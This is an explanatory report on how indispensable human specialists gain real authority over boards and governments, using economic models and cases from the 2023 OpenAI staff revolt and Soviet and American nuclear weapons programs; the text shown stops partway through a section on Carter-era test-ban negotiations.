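# When Irreplaceable Experts Can Overrule Their Overseers: Nuclear Weapons Programs, Trading Firms and AI Labs

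## What does it mean for experts to hold a veto over their overseers?

People with legal authority over a technical organization sometimes cannot use it, because the specialists who do the work would leave if they did. On a Friday in November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the three directors still holding out resigned and reversed the decision (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023).

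An *overseer* is whoever has the legal right to direct, approve or stop a piece of work, such as a board, parent company, regulator, ministry or legislature. This right is the overseer's *formal authority*. *Real authority* is effective control over what people decide and do, and someone can have much of one kind of authority and little of the other. Specialists hold an *expert veto* when they can block or reverse an overseer's decision because the overseer cannot do without them. The veto depends on who can do the work and where else they could do it, rather than on a charter or statute, so it can grow or vanish without any legal change.

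### Leaving, knowing and signing

Experts get power over their overseers in three ways that people often confuse. They can leave, they can know things the overseer cannot check, and the overseer may need their signature.

One way experts can block a decision is by threatening to leave. For example, the owner of a small restaurant wants a cheaper menu, and the only cook who can run the kitchen lets it be known that she would rather work across the street. She has made an *exit threat*, a stated or understood intention to leave if a decision stands. The job across the street is her *outside option*, what she would get by leaving. The *replacement time* is the weeks or months the owner would need to get the kitchen running as well without her. She is a *key person*, someone whose departure would stop or badly damage an essential activity. The owner might offer her a *retention payment*, money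 an employer promises for staying until a set date, such as a bonus if she stays until September. That would help keep her through the summer, but afterward the owner would depend on her as much as before unless someone else had learned the job.

A car mechanic has the second kind of power. The mechanic tells a driver that the brakes need replacing, and the driver, who cannot tell a worn disc from a sound one, pays. The mechanic makes no threat. The decision is the driver's in the sense that he could refuse, but he relies on the mechanic's description of the facts and will not watch the work being done.

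An electrician who declines to certify a homeowner's new wiring is using the third kind. In industry, such a refusal can hold up hundreds of people. *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996) describes plants where maintenance crews may not touch a piece of equipment until a shift supervisor from the operations department has signed the work order. A supervisor who thinks a job is poorly prepared will postpone it, even if the foreman complains about idle workers. This sign-off resembles, on a smaller scale, *certification*, a formal statement by experts, required by law or policy, that a system is safe or works. Unlike the cook, the supervisor need not be hard to replace, and the plant has other supervisors. The power comes from a rule, and the rule is useful only if the signer may refuse, so if an overseer punishes refusals, people will have no reason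 to trust the signatures.

Each kind of power therefore needs a different remedy. A second mechanic's opinion helps the driver but not the restaurant owner, who could instead keep the cook with a retention payment. Such a payment would not make a dishonest mechanic honest. In practice, some experts hold more than one of the three kinds of power. An expert who leaves takes her knowledge with her, and one who resigns rather than certify something uses both her power to withhold approval and her power to leave.

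### Stopping and directing

Most overseers keep the *power to stop*, the ability to halt work. A board can close a project, a legislature can end its funding, and a regulator can withdraw a license. The *power to direct* is the ability to have the work continue in the way the overseer chooses, and it depends far more on other people's cooperation. An overseer can halt a laboratory by locking the doors and ending salaries, but running it on new terms requires skilled people to keep coming to work and apply their skill to a plan they may dislike.

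Suppose a dispute between experts and their overseer can end in one of three ways: the work continues on the experts' terms, it continues on the overseer's terms, or it stops. On paper, the overseer may choose any of them. If the experts threaten to leave, the overseer can no longer continue the work on its own terms, at least until it can replace them, so it must either give way or stop the work. An overseer that needs the work will give way. One that would rather stop the work than accept the experts' terms can let them leave. The threat has then failed, but the overseer still doesn't get the outcome it originally wanted.

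In the OpenAI dispute, Noam Brown, a research scientist who had signed the employees' letter, warned that without Altman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). That warning would frighten the board only if it wanted the company to survive. The signers also alleged, in the text printed by Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, that the board had told the company's leaders that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. If the board meant this, it would be very hard to sway by threatening to quit.

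A threat to leave mainly weakens an overseer's power to direct the experts' work, but it can also weaken the power to stop it. If the experts can continue the same work elsewhere, closing the organization does not end the work. The OpenAI staff wrote that Microsoft had assured all of them of positions, according to Fortune (2023). For an owner who cares about the business, this makes the loss worse. An overseer concerned with the work itself, such as a regulator worried about a dangerous technology, may have less power to stop it than it seems.

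Staff can also weaken their overseers' power to direct them without quitting. *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* reports that employees in several branches of French public administration have struck by obeying every written rule to the letter, which slows the work until it stops. Crozier takes the tactic as proof that rules never cover everything, so managers depend on goodwill that they cannot order and have to bargain for. Supervisors can stop work themselves by withholding a required signature, but they can use this power to delay a job far more easily than to have it done their way.

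### Why other people cannot simply take over

Specialists are hard to replace quickly because much of what they know is *tacit knowledge*, skill and judgment that they have not written down and perhaps cannot. *Repair in Socio-technical Systems* (Colmellere, 2015) describes a pharmaceutical plant that lost three weeks of production because the people investigating a breakdown lacked such knowledge. In April 2004, a nozzle stopped holding its vacuum. A task force of the production engineer, the head of maintenance and the plant's process expert tried one diagnosis after another. They asked the technician who normally looked after the device only after they had run out of ideas. He traced the fault to a small alteration that a colleague had made to improve the device's performance, and the repair took a few hours.

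This story involves two kinds of missing knowledge. Someone could have recorded the alteration, but the plant kept poor records. Colmellere also draws on earlier studies of repair workers, whose skills of hand, ear and eye are not fully explicit even to the workers themselves, so a better logbook would not capture them. Bourrier similarly argues that written procedures at nuclear plants are never complete. At a French plant she had studied earlier, management left gaps in the procedures and workers filled them as they went along, which let them show their competence and keep some autonomy.

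Experts can be essential to an organization and still have little say in how it is run, as the aftermath at the pharmaceutical plant suggests. Its managers had just learned at great expense that they could not do without their maintenance technicians. They added a maintenance engineer to the shop's management team, but kept the number of technicians the same and went on subcontracting on the same terms.

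### Where the idea comes from

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of overseers' weakness relative to experts in *Bureaucracy* (English translation 1968). He wrote that the political master always stands before the trained official as "a dilettante facing the expert", whether the master is a king, a president, a parliament or the people voting in a referendum. His example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose officials ignored his angry decrees to abolish serfdom as an amateur's passing ideas. They did not need to threaten resignation, because an absolute monarch learns what becomes of his orders only from the people who are supposed to carry them out. Weber added that officials protect this advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret.

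Yet Weber denied that being indispensable is enough to give a group power. If it were, slaves would have held power in every economy that ran on their labor. A state cannot do without its officials as a body, but a monarch can easily replace an awkward one when ambitious juniors are waiting for the post. Only officials with means of their own can afford to risk their jobs. In this report's terms, Weber's officials were strong in knowledge but weak in exit, because they could be replaced quickly and had poor outside options. He also described the ruler's traditional defense, a council in which experts argue in front of him so that he can use some to keep the others in check. This works well when experts disagree, but gives little protection if they would all walk out together.

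Michel Crozier found the same dependence at the bottom of an organization. From 1956, he studied the factories of France's tobacco industry, then a state monopoly (Musselin, 2024, *Michel Crozier*). Written rules settled almost everything in them. Seniority decided who got which job, and the foremen had so little discretion that the production workers hardly had feelings about them either way. Machine breakdowns were the exception, because no rule could determine when one would happen or how long it would last. Only about a dozen men in each workshop handled breakdowns, according to a teaching case from Université Paris-Saclay. They had passed difficult trade tests to get the job. Crozier and Friedberg (1980), in *Actors and Systems*, call these maintenance workers the real "bosses" of the shop. To keep that power, they hid the machine plans and the maintenance bulletins.

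Crozier concluded from the case that whoever controls an uncertainty that affects other people has power over them, and that this power grows as other uncertainties are removed. So an overseer who tightens the rules for everybody except the experts makes the experts stronger, as long as nobody can reduce the experts' own work to rules. Some of the maintenance workers' irreplaceability came from the machines and their own training, but they had created some of it themselves by hiding the plans.

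In 1971 David Hickson and four colleagues turned the idea into a theory they could test on the departments of small breweries and packaging factories. Hickson later summarized the theory in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, where he attributed a department's power to a combination of coping with uncertainty, being hard to replace, and being central to what other departments do. People tend to forget centrality. A firm may employ the only living person who has mastered an obsolete instrument, but that person will have no veto if nobody's work depends on the instrument.

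None of this concerns people who leave. The usual starting point for that subject is a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* summarizes the book as giving dissatisfied members of any group two basic choices: exit, which is leaving, and voice, which is trying to persuade the others to change. According to Lowenstein (2025), the idea grew from a puzzle about Nigeria's railways, which performed badly yet provoked no clamor for reform, because the angriest freight customers had switched to private truckers and no longer complained to the railways. Easy exit weakens voice, but voice also needs some possibility of exit, because otherwise nobody has a reason to listen.

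An exit threat is voice backed by the possibility of exit, and it works before anyone has left. An overseer may be content to see a few critics leave one at a time, as Nigeria's railways were rid of their most demanding customers. The threat becomes a veto when those who would leave are too many or too hard to replace, and when the overseer learns of it before the decision is final. Looking back on his book, Hirschman noted that he had generally assumed people lose nothing by leaving, except where loyalty held them back. That assumption fits a customer changing shippers better than an employee with a pension and a team of colleagues. An offer to hire the whole team matters so much partly because employees can then leave without losing their colleagues.

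### Whose threat is it?

Experts can also be loyal to a person. They sometimes threaten to leave for their own reasons, because they think a decision is dangerous or want better pay or more say in the work. In other cases they threaten to leave in support of a leader's demand. A chief executive may be easy to replace as a manager and still be able to defeat a board if the irreplaceable experts would leave too. The two cases can look identical to outsiders because the same experts sign the letter threatening to leave.

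Experts with their own grievance pose a different problem for the overseer than experts who are loyal to a leader. Those with a grievance can say what would satisfy them, and the overseer can bargain with them, perhaps group by group. When the staff are loyal to a leader, concessions to them may not address the dispute at all, and removing the leader, the usual remedy for a bad one, sets off the staff departures the overseer fears. Many of the staff may also be unsure what they are defending, particularly if most of what they know about the quarrel comes from the leader's side.

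Such loyalty is not automatic, and leaders overestimate it. Weber describes how Bismarck, over many years as chancellor, removed every independent statesman from among his ministers. When he resigned, he was surprised that the ministers kept running their departments as if one official had merely replaced another. They had been loyal to the office. If they had left with Bismarck, he would have held an expert veto over the Kaiser.

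### Three fields

In nuclear weapons programs, trading firms and AI labs, a small number of specialists work under overseers whose legal rights are fairly clear, but the three differ in the conditions that ought to matter most. Weapons scientists work in secret for a state monopoly, so they have almost nowhere else to practice their craft, and outsiders can hardly check what they report. Traders are highly paid and can move to a competitor or start their own firm. AI labs bid against one another for the same researchers, and someone who resigns from one lab can be doing much the same work at another within weeks.

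## When is a threat to leave credible, and how much does it buy?

Even experts with nowhere else to work can control a decision if their overseer knows too little to make it alone. What a threat to leave adds is easiest to see by starting with a model in which nobody can leave.

### Power without a threat

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models the gap between formal and real authority. An overseer hires an expert to find a project and carry it out. Several candidate projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that anyone who hadn't studied them would rather do nothing than pick one blindly. The overseer wants profit, while the expert cares about other things, such as interesting work, career prospects or an easier life, so they may favor different projects.

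The overseer learns the facts with probability E and the expert with probability e, and each can raise that probability by investigating harder. If the overseer learns the facts, it picks the option it likes best, whatever the expert recommends. If only the expert learns them, she recommends her own favorite, and the overseer approves it because on average it is better for the overseer than doing nothing. If neither learns them, nothing happens. The expert therefore decides in effect with probability (1 − E)e, even though the overseer has the formal authority to overrule her at any time.

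If a board learns the facts in one case out of five (E = 0.2) and its chief scientist learns them in nine out of ten (e = 0.9), the board gets its own choice 20% of the time. The scientist gets hers 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough to act. If the board hires advisers and raises E to 0.6, the scientist's share falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%.

That second figure assumes that she keeps working as hard as before, but in the model she would work less. She investigates because she may get her favorite project approved, and the return on her effort is proportional to 1 − E, the chance that the board will not overrule her. When E rises from 0.2 to 0.6, that return halves. Suppose, for illustration, that her chance of learning the facts also halves, to 0.45. She then decides in only 18% of cases, but the share of cases in which nobody knows enough to act grows from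 8% to 22%.

Whether the board gains depends on how much it and the scientist agree. If the scientist's favorite is worth on average half as much to the board as the board's own favorite, the board's share of the best possible value rises from 56% to 69%. If her favorite is worth 80% as much, the share falls from 77.6% to 74.4%, and the board still has to pay the advisers. Closely scrutinizing an expert who mostly wants the same things can therefore leave an overseer worse off.

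This does not apply to every kind of checking. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases like embezzlement or tax evasion, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and more checking simply improves behavior. A board that audits whether its engineers ran the required safety tests is doing this kind of checking, unlike one that second-guesses which line of research to pursue.

In an extension of the model, the expert can share information that makes the overseer's own investigation easier. She does so only if she would do better under a well-informed overseer than by keeping her own chance to decide. An expert who nearly always learns the facts, and whose interests differ from the overseer's, therefore withholds the information. The maintenance workers in the tobacco factories Crozier studied likewise hid the machine plans.

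Aghion and Tirole also list circumstances that increase an expert's real authority without changing anyone's formal rights. An overseer with too many people or activities to supervise examines each one less. Urgency has a similar effect, because time spent investigating delays the project. Company directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them usually have to approve it as it stands. Performance pay makes the expert search harder for projects and gives the overseer less reason to check them. When there are several overseers, each may leave the checking to the others, or the expert may play them off against one another, although an expert who needs the consent of all of them can end up weaker. An overseer may also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Aghion and Tirole show that a well-run organization always deliberately overloads its managers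 to some degree, because a promise not to interfere is more believable from a manager who is too busy to do so.

In the basic model, the expert never quits, because the overseer's choice never leaves the expert worse off than having no project. Quitting becomes relevant once the overseer might choose something the expert would hate. In Marino, Matsusaka and Zabojnik's *Disobedience and Authority*, which models workers who can disobey their boss, workers gain authority if they are expensive to replace or don't mind looking for another job, even if they know nothing the boss doesn't. So an overseer who knew everything the expert knows could still have to give way.

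### When the overseer gives way

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas about exit and voice into a formal game. A government takes something from a citizen, who can leave, protest or put up with it. The government gives it back only if the citizen would rather leave than accept the loss and the government values keeping her more than it values what it took. By the same logic, a researcher's threat to leave gives her power over a laboratory only if she has somewhere to go and the laboratory needs her, so even five job offers don't help her if it can do without her.

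Their example is East Germany, where most observers thought the communist government was stable and fairly independent of its citizens. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germans could suddenly leave. Citizens who had been quiet began to protest, and the government, which had depended on them all along, gave way. Similarly, an overseer can depend heavily on its experts for years without any sign of it until a new employer appears.

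As a rough illustration, suppose an overseer gives way when the chance that the experts will leave, multiplied by the loss if they do, exceeds the cost of conceding. No organization is known to use this rule. If losing a group of experts would cost a company $50 million a month and replacing them would take 12 months, the total loss would be $600 million. If the company thinks there is a 30% chance that they will leave, its expected loss is $180 million, so under this rule it would accept a demand that costs $100 million.

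If the company can replace the experts in six months instead of 12, the total loss falls to $300 million and the expected loss to $90 million. That is less than the concession, so the company should refuse, even though the experts are just as angry and have the same offers elsewhere. It should now yield only if it puts the chance of departure above about 33%, rather than 17%. Shortening the replacement time is therefore an important remedy.

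The chance of departure in this rule is the extra chance that a refusal creates, since experts who would leave anyway give the overseer no reason to concede. The loss includes only what the overseer cares about, so it may be close to zero for a board that would accept the end of the company. The rule also depends on estimates that each side has an interest in distorting. Experts, for example, gain if the overseer believes that they are irreplaceable and about to leave.

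In a longer version of the game, Clark and colleagues let the government first decide whether to take anything from the citizen. It does not try if it needs the citizen and the citizen could leave. The most powerful people therefore seldom have to threaten anyone. When a threat does become public, often either the overseer did not realize how much it needed the experts, or the experts overestimated how much it did. Open confrontations are a skewed sample, so counting the disputes that experts win and lose would miss the decisions that overseers never dared to propose.

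### How the gains divide

The rule predicts whether an overseer will accept a given demand, but not how large a demand the experts could make. A common way to estimate that is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. If the parties to a project joined one at a time, and each received whatever it added to what the group could already produce, a party's Shapley value would be the average amount it received over all possible orders of joining.

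A hypothetical project worth $90 million needs both an expert and an owner, who supplies the equipment and legal rights. Neither can produce anything alone, so whoever joins second adds the full $90 million. If each is equally likely to join second and is paid the average of what they add, each gets $45 million.

If a second expert can do the same job equally well, there are six possible orders of arrival. The owner adds 90 whenever at least one expert is already there, which happens in four of the six, so the owner's average is 60. An expert adds 90 only if she arrives after the owner and before the other expert, which happens in one of the six, so her average is 15. If the project instead needs both experts, whoever arrives last completes it, and each of the three parties averages 30.

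| Who bargains with the owner | Owner | Each expert | Experts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One essential expert | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Two interchangeable experts, separately | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| Two interchangeable experts, as a bloc | 45 | 22.5 | 45 |
| Two essential experts, separately | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Two essential experts, as a bloc | 45 | 22.5 | 45 |

*Shares of a $90 million project, in millions of dollars.*

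Bargaining as a bloc helps interchangeable experts and hurts essential ones. When two interchangeable experts unite, the owner can no longer play them off against each other, and their joint share rises from 30 to 45. Two essential experts each already hold a veto, so uniting leaves them with one veto instead of two, and their joint share falls from 60 to 45. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) found the same pattern in a model of two groups of workers, who organize jointly if one group can stand in for the other and separately if production needs both. A mass letter therefore makes most financial sense for staff whom the company could replace one by one. If the few essential people sign as well, they probably have some motive besides their own share.

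*Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1993) reaches the same numbers from a more realistic starting point than Shapley's abstract formula, which has employees arrive in random order. Employees can usually quit and firms can usually dismiss them, so either side can reopen a wage agreement at any time before the work is done. If one employee leaves, the rest renegotiate with a firm that now needs them more. Stole and Zwiebel look for wages that nobody would want to reopen, assuming that the firm and each employee split the gains from working together equally. The firm's profit then equals the average of what it would have earned, at ordinary market wages, with no employees, with one, with two and so on up to its actual number. For two interchangeable experts with no other source of income, that is the average of 0, 90 and 90, or 60. For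 two essential experts, it is the average of 0, 0 and 90, or 30.

The formula also shows how much an outside option is worth. An expert bargaining alone gets the midpoint between what the project earns and what she could earn elsewhere. If she could earn nothing elsewhere, she would get $45 million of a $90 million project. A rival's offer of $30 million raises her share to $60 million, and she doesn't have to take the rival's job to get it.

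A firm may therefore hire people it doesn't need. In Stole and Zwiebel's example, one worker produces 6 units of revenue, a second adds only 1, and either could earn 2 elsewhere. With one worker, the firm pays a wage of 4 and keeps 2. With two, it pays each of them about 2.33 and keeps about 2.33. The second worker adds less than he could earn elsewhere, but employing him is profitable because he weakens his colleague's bargaining position. For the same kind of reason, the firm may choose a less productive technology if that lets it get most of its output from the first few people it employs. A deputy to a key person may likewise be worth employing even if he sits idle.

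The equal division between interchangeable experts depends on how the firm bargains with them. Stole and Zwiebel (1996), in *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*, argued that it results when the firm bargains with its employees in turn. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, found a mistake in that part of the argument. An extra dollar for an employee early in the queue costs the firm less than a dollar, because the firm then pays later employees less. Early bargainers therefore get more than late ones, and the firm gains no more than the last in line. The original result about wages that nobody would want to renegotiate still stands. Brügemann and colleagues restore the Shapley values by changing the process so that an employee who turns down the firm's offer goes to the back of the queue. An owner who can turn to someone else when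 one expert holds out will thus do better than one who must settle with each before speaking to the next.

### Why experts find it hard to leave together

All of this treats a bloc as a single person, but its members each decide whether to leave. Someone who resigns alone loses her colleagues and her project, while the organization carries on. If most of the team resigns with her, she keeps her colleagues, and the organization may have nobody left to train replacements. So each person may be willing to leave only if enough others do, and a team whose members all want to leave can stay because nobody wants to go first.

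In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) described such situations by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person with a threshold of 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, nobody follows the first rioter. Although the two crowds are almost identical, a newspaper would describe the first as a mob and the second as law-abiding people watching a troublemaker.

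Granovetter applied the idea to strikes, where being one of only a few strikers is risky. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than those with it. An employer ready to hire people who are thinking of quitting lowers their thresholds, as Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff presumably did. In the crowd that stalled, lowering every threshold by one is enough to bring out all 100 people. An offer that makes each person only slightly more willing to leave can therefore be enough, if it closes the gap at which the process would have stopped.

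An overseer should not count on such gaps, particularly in a large organization. Granovetter assumed that people always act once the number of others acting reaches their threshold, and never before. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds some randomness, so that people occasionally act early or fail to act. In its simulations, a single missing threshold was much less likely to stop the process, and the process sometimes started even in groups where nobody had been willing to go first. Both effects were stronger in larger groups.

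Signing a letter takes much less commitment than resigning. Signers give up no salary, and they can withdraw their names or not follow through. Many letters say only that the signers may leave, or will leave unless something happens, so if the overseer gives way, nobody finds out who meant it. Early signers take a risk, since they have put their names to a challenge that may fail. Those who sign after most of their colleagues risk very little, and may find it more awkward to refuse. The last few hundred names on a long letter are therefore weak evidence of how many people would actually leave.

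Even so, the letter can change how many people would leave, because it shows each employee how many others have at least contemplated leaving, and some would go only if many others did. It also arrives before the overseer's decision is final, when it is still easier to back down. An overseer can better judge the chance of departures by looking at who has signed than by counting signatures, and by finding out whether the key people have written offers, whether those offers cover their teams, and when the offers expire.

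### A checklist for judging a threat

An expert's outside option depends on what she can take with her. Hart and Moore, in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, argued that owning what other people need for their work gives the owner power over them. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016) retells their story of a tycoon, a boat owner and a chef who plan a voyage together. The trip cannot happen without both the tycoon and the boat owner, so the boat should belong to one of those two, and they can pay the chef what he adds. If the chef owned it, he could block the trip even though any competent cook could replace him. Van den Steen (2010), in *Interpersonal Authority in a Theory of the Firm*, likewise argues that managers have authority over employees who openly disagree with them partly because asset ownership is concentrated in the firm.

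A threat to leave deserves to be taken seriously to the extent that the answers to these questions are yes:

- Would the experts be better off leaving than staying on the overseer's terms? A job offer in writing is stronger evidence than a general demand for their skills.
- Does the overseer need the work to continue, and would replacing these people take long? If it would be content to see the work stop, the threat has little force.
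- Can they leave together? They need some way to learn one another's intentions, and they will find it easier if one employer will take the whole team.
- Is the decision urgent? A looming deadline makes each month of lost work more expensive and leaves the overseer less time to check the experts' claims or line up substitutes.
- Could they do the same work elsewhere? They may need computing power, laboratories or classified data that they cannot take along. A rival can buy computer chips, but it cannot buy a legal right to see state secrets.

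If the experts cannot work without the overseer's equipment, and the equipment is useless without the experts, the two sides are like the owner and the single expert who split 90 equally. Owning the equipment then prevents the experts from taking everything, but it doesn't let the overseer set the terms alone.

These models leave out much that matters in real disputes, most obviously loyalty. Clark and colleagues use the word for what people do when they have no way out, but Hirschman meant an attachment that keeps people from leaving even when they could. Attachment to the organization makes people less likely to leave, though they may become more likely to if they are attached to a leader who has been dismissed.

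Reputation also matters, because the two sides usually have to deal with each other again. If an expert threatens to quit and then stays, her next threat will be less credible, so she may quit after a threat fails even if leaving makes her worse off. An overseer that gives in may face more demands. In the earlier example, the company yielded because it expected to lose $180 million by refusing and $100 million by yielding. If yielding were certain to bring a second demand of the same size, and the company expected to meet that one too, yielding would cost $200 million and the company would do better to refuse.

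Refusing the experts' demands can also hurt the overseer later, even if all of them stay. Experts who lose a dispute may put less effort into the work or share less of what they know. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this is a fall in e, the agent's effort to learn about possible projects, and the overseer may then receive fewer good proposals.

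## How much power did nuclear weapons scientists have over their governments?

Governments overruled nuclear weapons scientists who only gave advice and carried on without most of those who left. Scientists had more power when a president needed them to vouch that the weapons would work, especially when he also had to convince the Senate.

### Advice and departures in the United States, 1945 to 1954

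In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the wartime atomic bomb project, argued against bombing Japanese cities. In the Franck report, named after their chairman, James Franck, they predicted that a surprise attack would lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations first. According to McGowan, the report went to a committee under the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. He consulted four other physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory. They replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

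On July 17, 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held the petition back until August 1, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Truman probably never saw it.

None of these scientists threatened anything, and by then a threat would have been useless. The Chicago laboratory had worked mainly on reactors and plutonium, and its part was essentially finished, so a strike there would not have delayed the bombs. Los Alamos was more central, but its staff did not act together. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb program, he left alone and the work continued. Stimson could also choose between experts who disagreed, an advantage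 that Weber said rulers have.

Far more scientists left after the war, when universities wanted them back. Oppenheimer resigned as director of Los Alamos in October 1945, and the laboratory's staff soon fell to roughly a third of its wartime peak of about 3,000. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over the weapons program. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, who sat on the commission's scientific advisory committee, recalls in *A Chemist in the White House* that the laboratory had become "somewhat disorganized" and that the committee had great influence on its recovery. The departures probably hurt the weapons program more than any protest did, but they gave the scientists who left no say in policy because they had not asked for anything in return for staying.

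Advisers again failed to sway the government in the dispute over the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet test, Seaborg's committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, recommended against a crash program to build one. Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed Los Alamos, told the National Security Archive that there was little dissent at the laboratory, and that most of it came from people close to Oppenheimer.

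Edward Teller had pressed harder for the hydrogen bomb than anyone. In September 1951 the director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, chose someone else to lead its development. Teller left within weeks, but Bradbury didn't give way. Teller had already contributed his most important idea, a design he and Stanislaw Ulam worked out early that year. The Los Alamos scientists exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device without him on November 1, 1952.

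Teller campaigned in Washington for a second weapons laboratory to compete with Los Alamos. He had support from the Air Force, members of Congress and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley. Oppenheimer's committee advised against it, but the Air Force signaled that it might sponsor a laboratory of its own, and in September 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission opened one at Livermore, California. Its first three tests failed. Teller's departure from Los Alamos would have achieved little by itself, since the government had a monopoly on bomb design and he had no rival employer to go to. But he found an overseer within the government, the Air Force, that was willing to compete with the commission.

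Oppenheimer's case shows how easily the government could dispense with an adviser. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on his loyalty and judgment, at which Teller testified against him. In June its members voted four to one against restoring his security clearance, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed protests, but almost all of them stayed, and both weapons laboratories went on designing and testing weapons. Oppenheimer had stepped down as director of Los Alamos nine years earlier, so the commission did not need him to keep the program going. It lost his advice, and other advisers learned that giving unwelcome advice could lead to losing their clearances. Withdrawing a clearance can come close to banning someone from a whole profession, a power that trading firms do not have over their employees.

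### When nobody may leave

The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge for 13 years when officials stopped him from returning there after a visit home in 1934. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, shows that he still had bargaining power, because keeping him in the country was not enough to get useful physics from him. Kapitsa said that he could not continue without better equipment, and he considered switching to physiology. The government built an institute for him in Moscow and used scarce foreign currency to buy the equipment from his Cambridge laboratory, but he still lost two years of research.

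In August 1945 Stalin's government put its atomic bomb project under Lavrenty Beria, who had long run the secret police. Kapitsa was one of only two scientists on the nine-member committee in charge. On October 3 he wrote to Stalin, complaining of Beria's rudeness and asking to resign. In a second letter, on November 25, he compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He proposed that administrators' orders should take effect only with a scientist's signature. He also asked "very insistently" to leave the committee, since most of its members rejected his suggestions.

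According to The New York Review of Books, people in the West believed Kapitsa had refused to work on the bomb, while he was also rumored to be the Soviet "atom tsar". Kozhevnikov reads Kapitsa's letters as an attempt to gain control of the project. On this reading, Kapitsa did not mean to resign and expected Stalin to give him more authority to keep him.

Stalin ignored the proposals but accepted the resignation, releasing Kapitsa from the bomb project in December 1945. The next summer a government commission, enlarged to include three engineers whom Kapitsa considered opponents, criticized his method of producing oxygen for industry. In August the government removed him as head of both the oxygen industry and his own institute. Kozhevnikov thinks Beria probably arranged his removal, though no document proves it. Kapitsa continued with small experiments at his country house and did not get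 the institute back until 1955, two years after Beria's arrest.

The Soviet project could do without Kapitsa. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, stayed, and Soviet scientists exploded their first bomb in August 1949. Kurchatov had pursued several ways of making bomb material at the same time, and the project's leaders gave similar tasks to two separate groups. Kapitsa thought this wasted scarce people. Kozhevnikov suggests that Beria may have wanted the duplication to keep scientists dependent on the central authorities. Whatever the motive, the duplication made almost any individual easier to replace.

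Physicists who cooperated had more power as a group. In his notes on a January 1946 meeting with Stalin, Kurchatov (1946) recorded a suggestion that he list everything he needed to speed up the work. The bomb project may also have protected physicists from a purge. At a meeting in August 1948, followers of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, won official backing to drive geneticists out of their posts. Officials then planned a similar meeting on physics for March 1949. Some university physicists hoped to use it against rivals at the Academy of Sciences, and Kapitsa was on the list of targets. The organizers postponed the meeting and never rescheduled it. Kozhevnikov thinks this was probably because Kurchatov intervened.

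In a better-known and more dramatic version of this story, Kurchatov warns Beria that the bomb depends on relativity and quantum mechanics, so banning the theories would mean giving up the bomb. Stalin then tells Beria to leave the physicists in peace, because they can always be shot later. The remark comes second-hand from people who repeated the story years afterward, and no record from the time confirms it.

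Scientists who cannot leave can still influence how their overseer treats them. Even a dictator who wants a working bomb has to give its designers equipment and colleagues and let them use correct physics. This dependence gave Soviet physicists some protection in their own field, but no say over what the state did with the bomb. Kapitsa lost his institute after he asked for authority over officials.

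### Did the laboratory directors turn Carter around?

President Jimmy Carter wanted a treaty to ban all nuclear tests but never completed one. In 1977 his negotiators proposed a ban that would last indefinitely. Leonard (2017), in a thesis based largely on documents from the Carter Library, reports that Carter cut the proposed term to five years on May 20, 1978. By July 11 he had accepted three years and decided not to send the treaty to the Senate before SALT II, an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit long-range nuclear weapons.

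Agnew, by then director of Los Alamos, later took much of the credit. In *The View from San Diego*, he told Mulkin that he and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, had "turned Carter around" in a meeting of almost two hours arranged by James Schlesinger, the energy secretary. The claim rests on Agnew's own recollection. As proof, he cited how many enemies he and Batzel had made on the other side.

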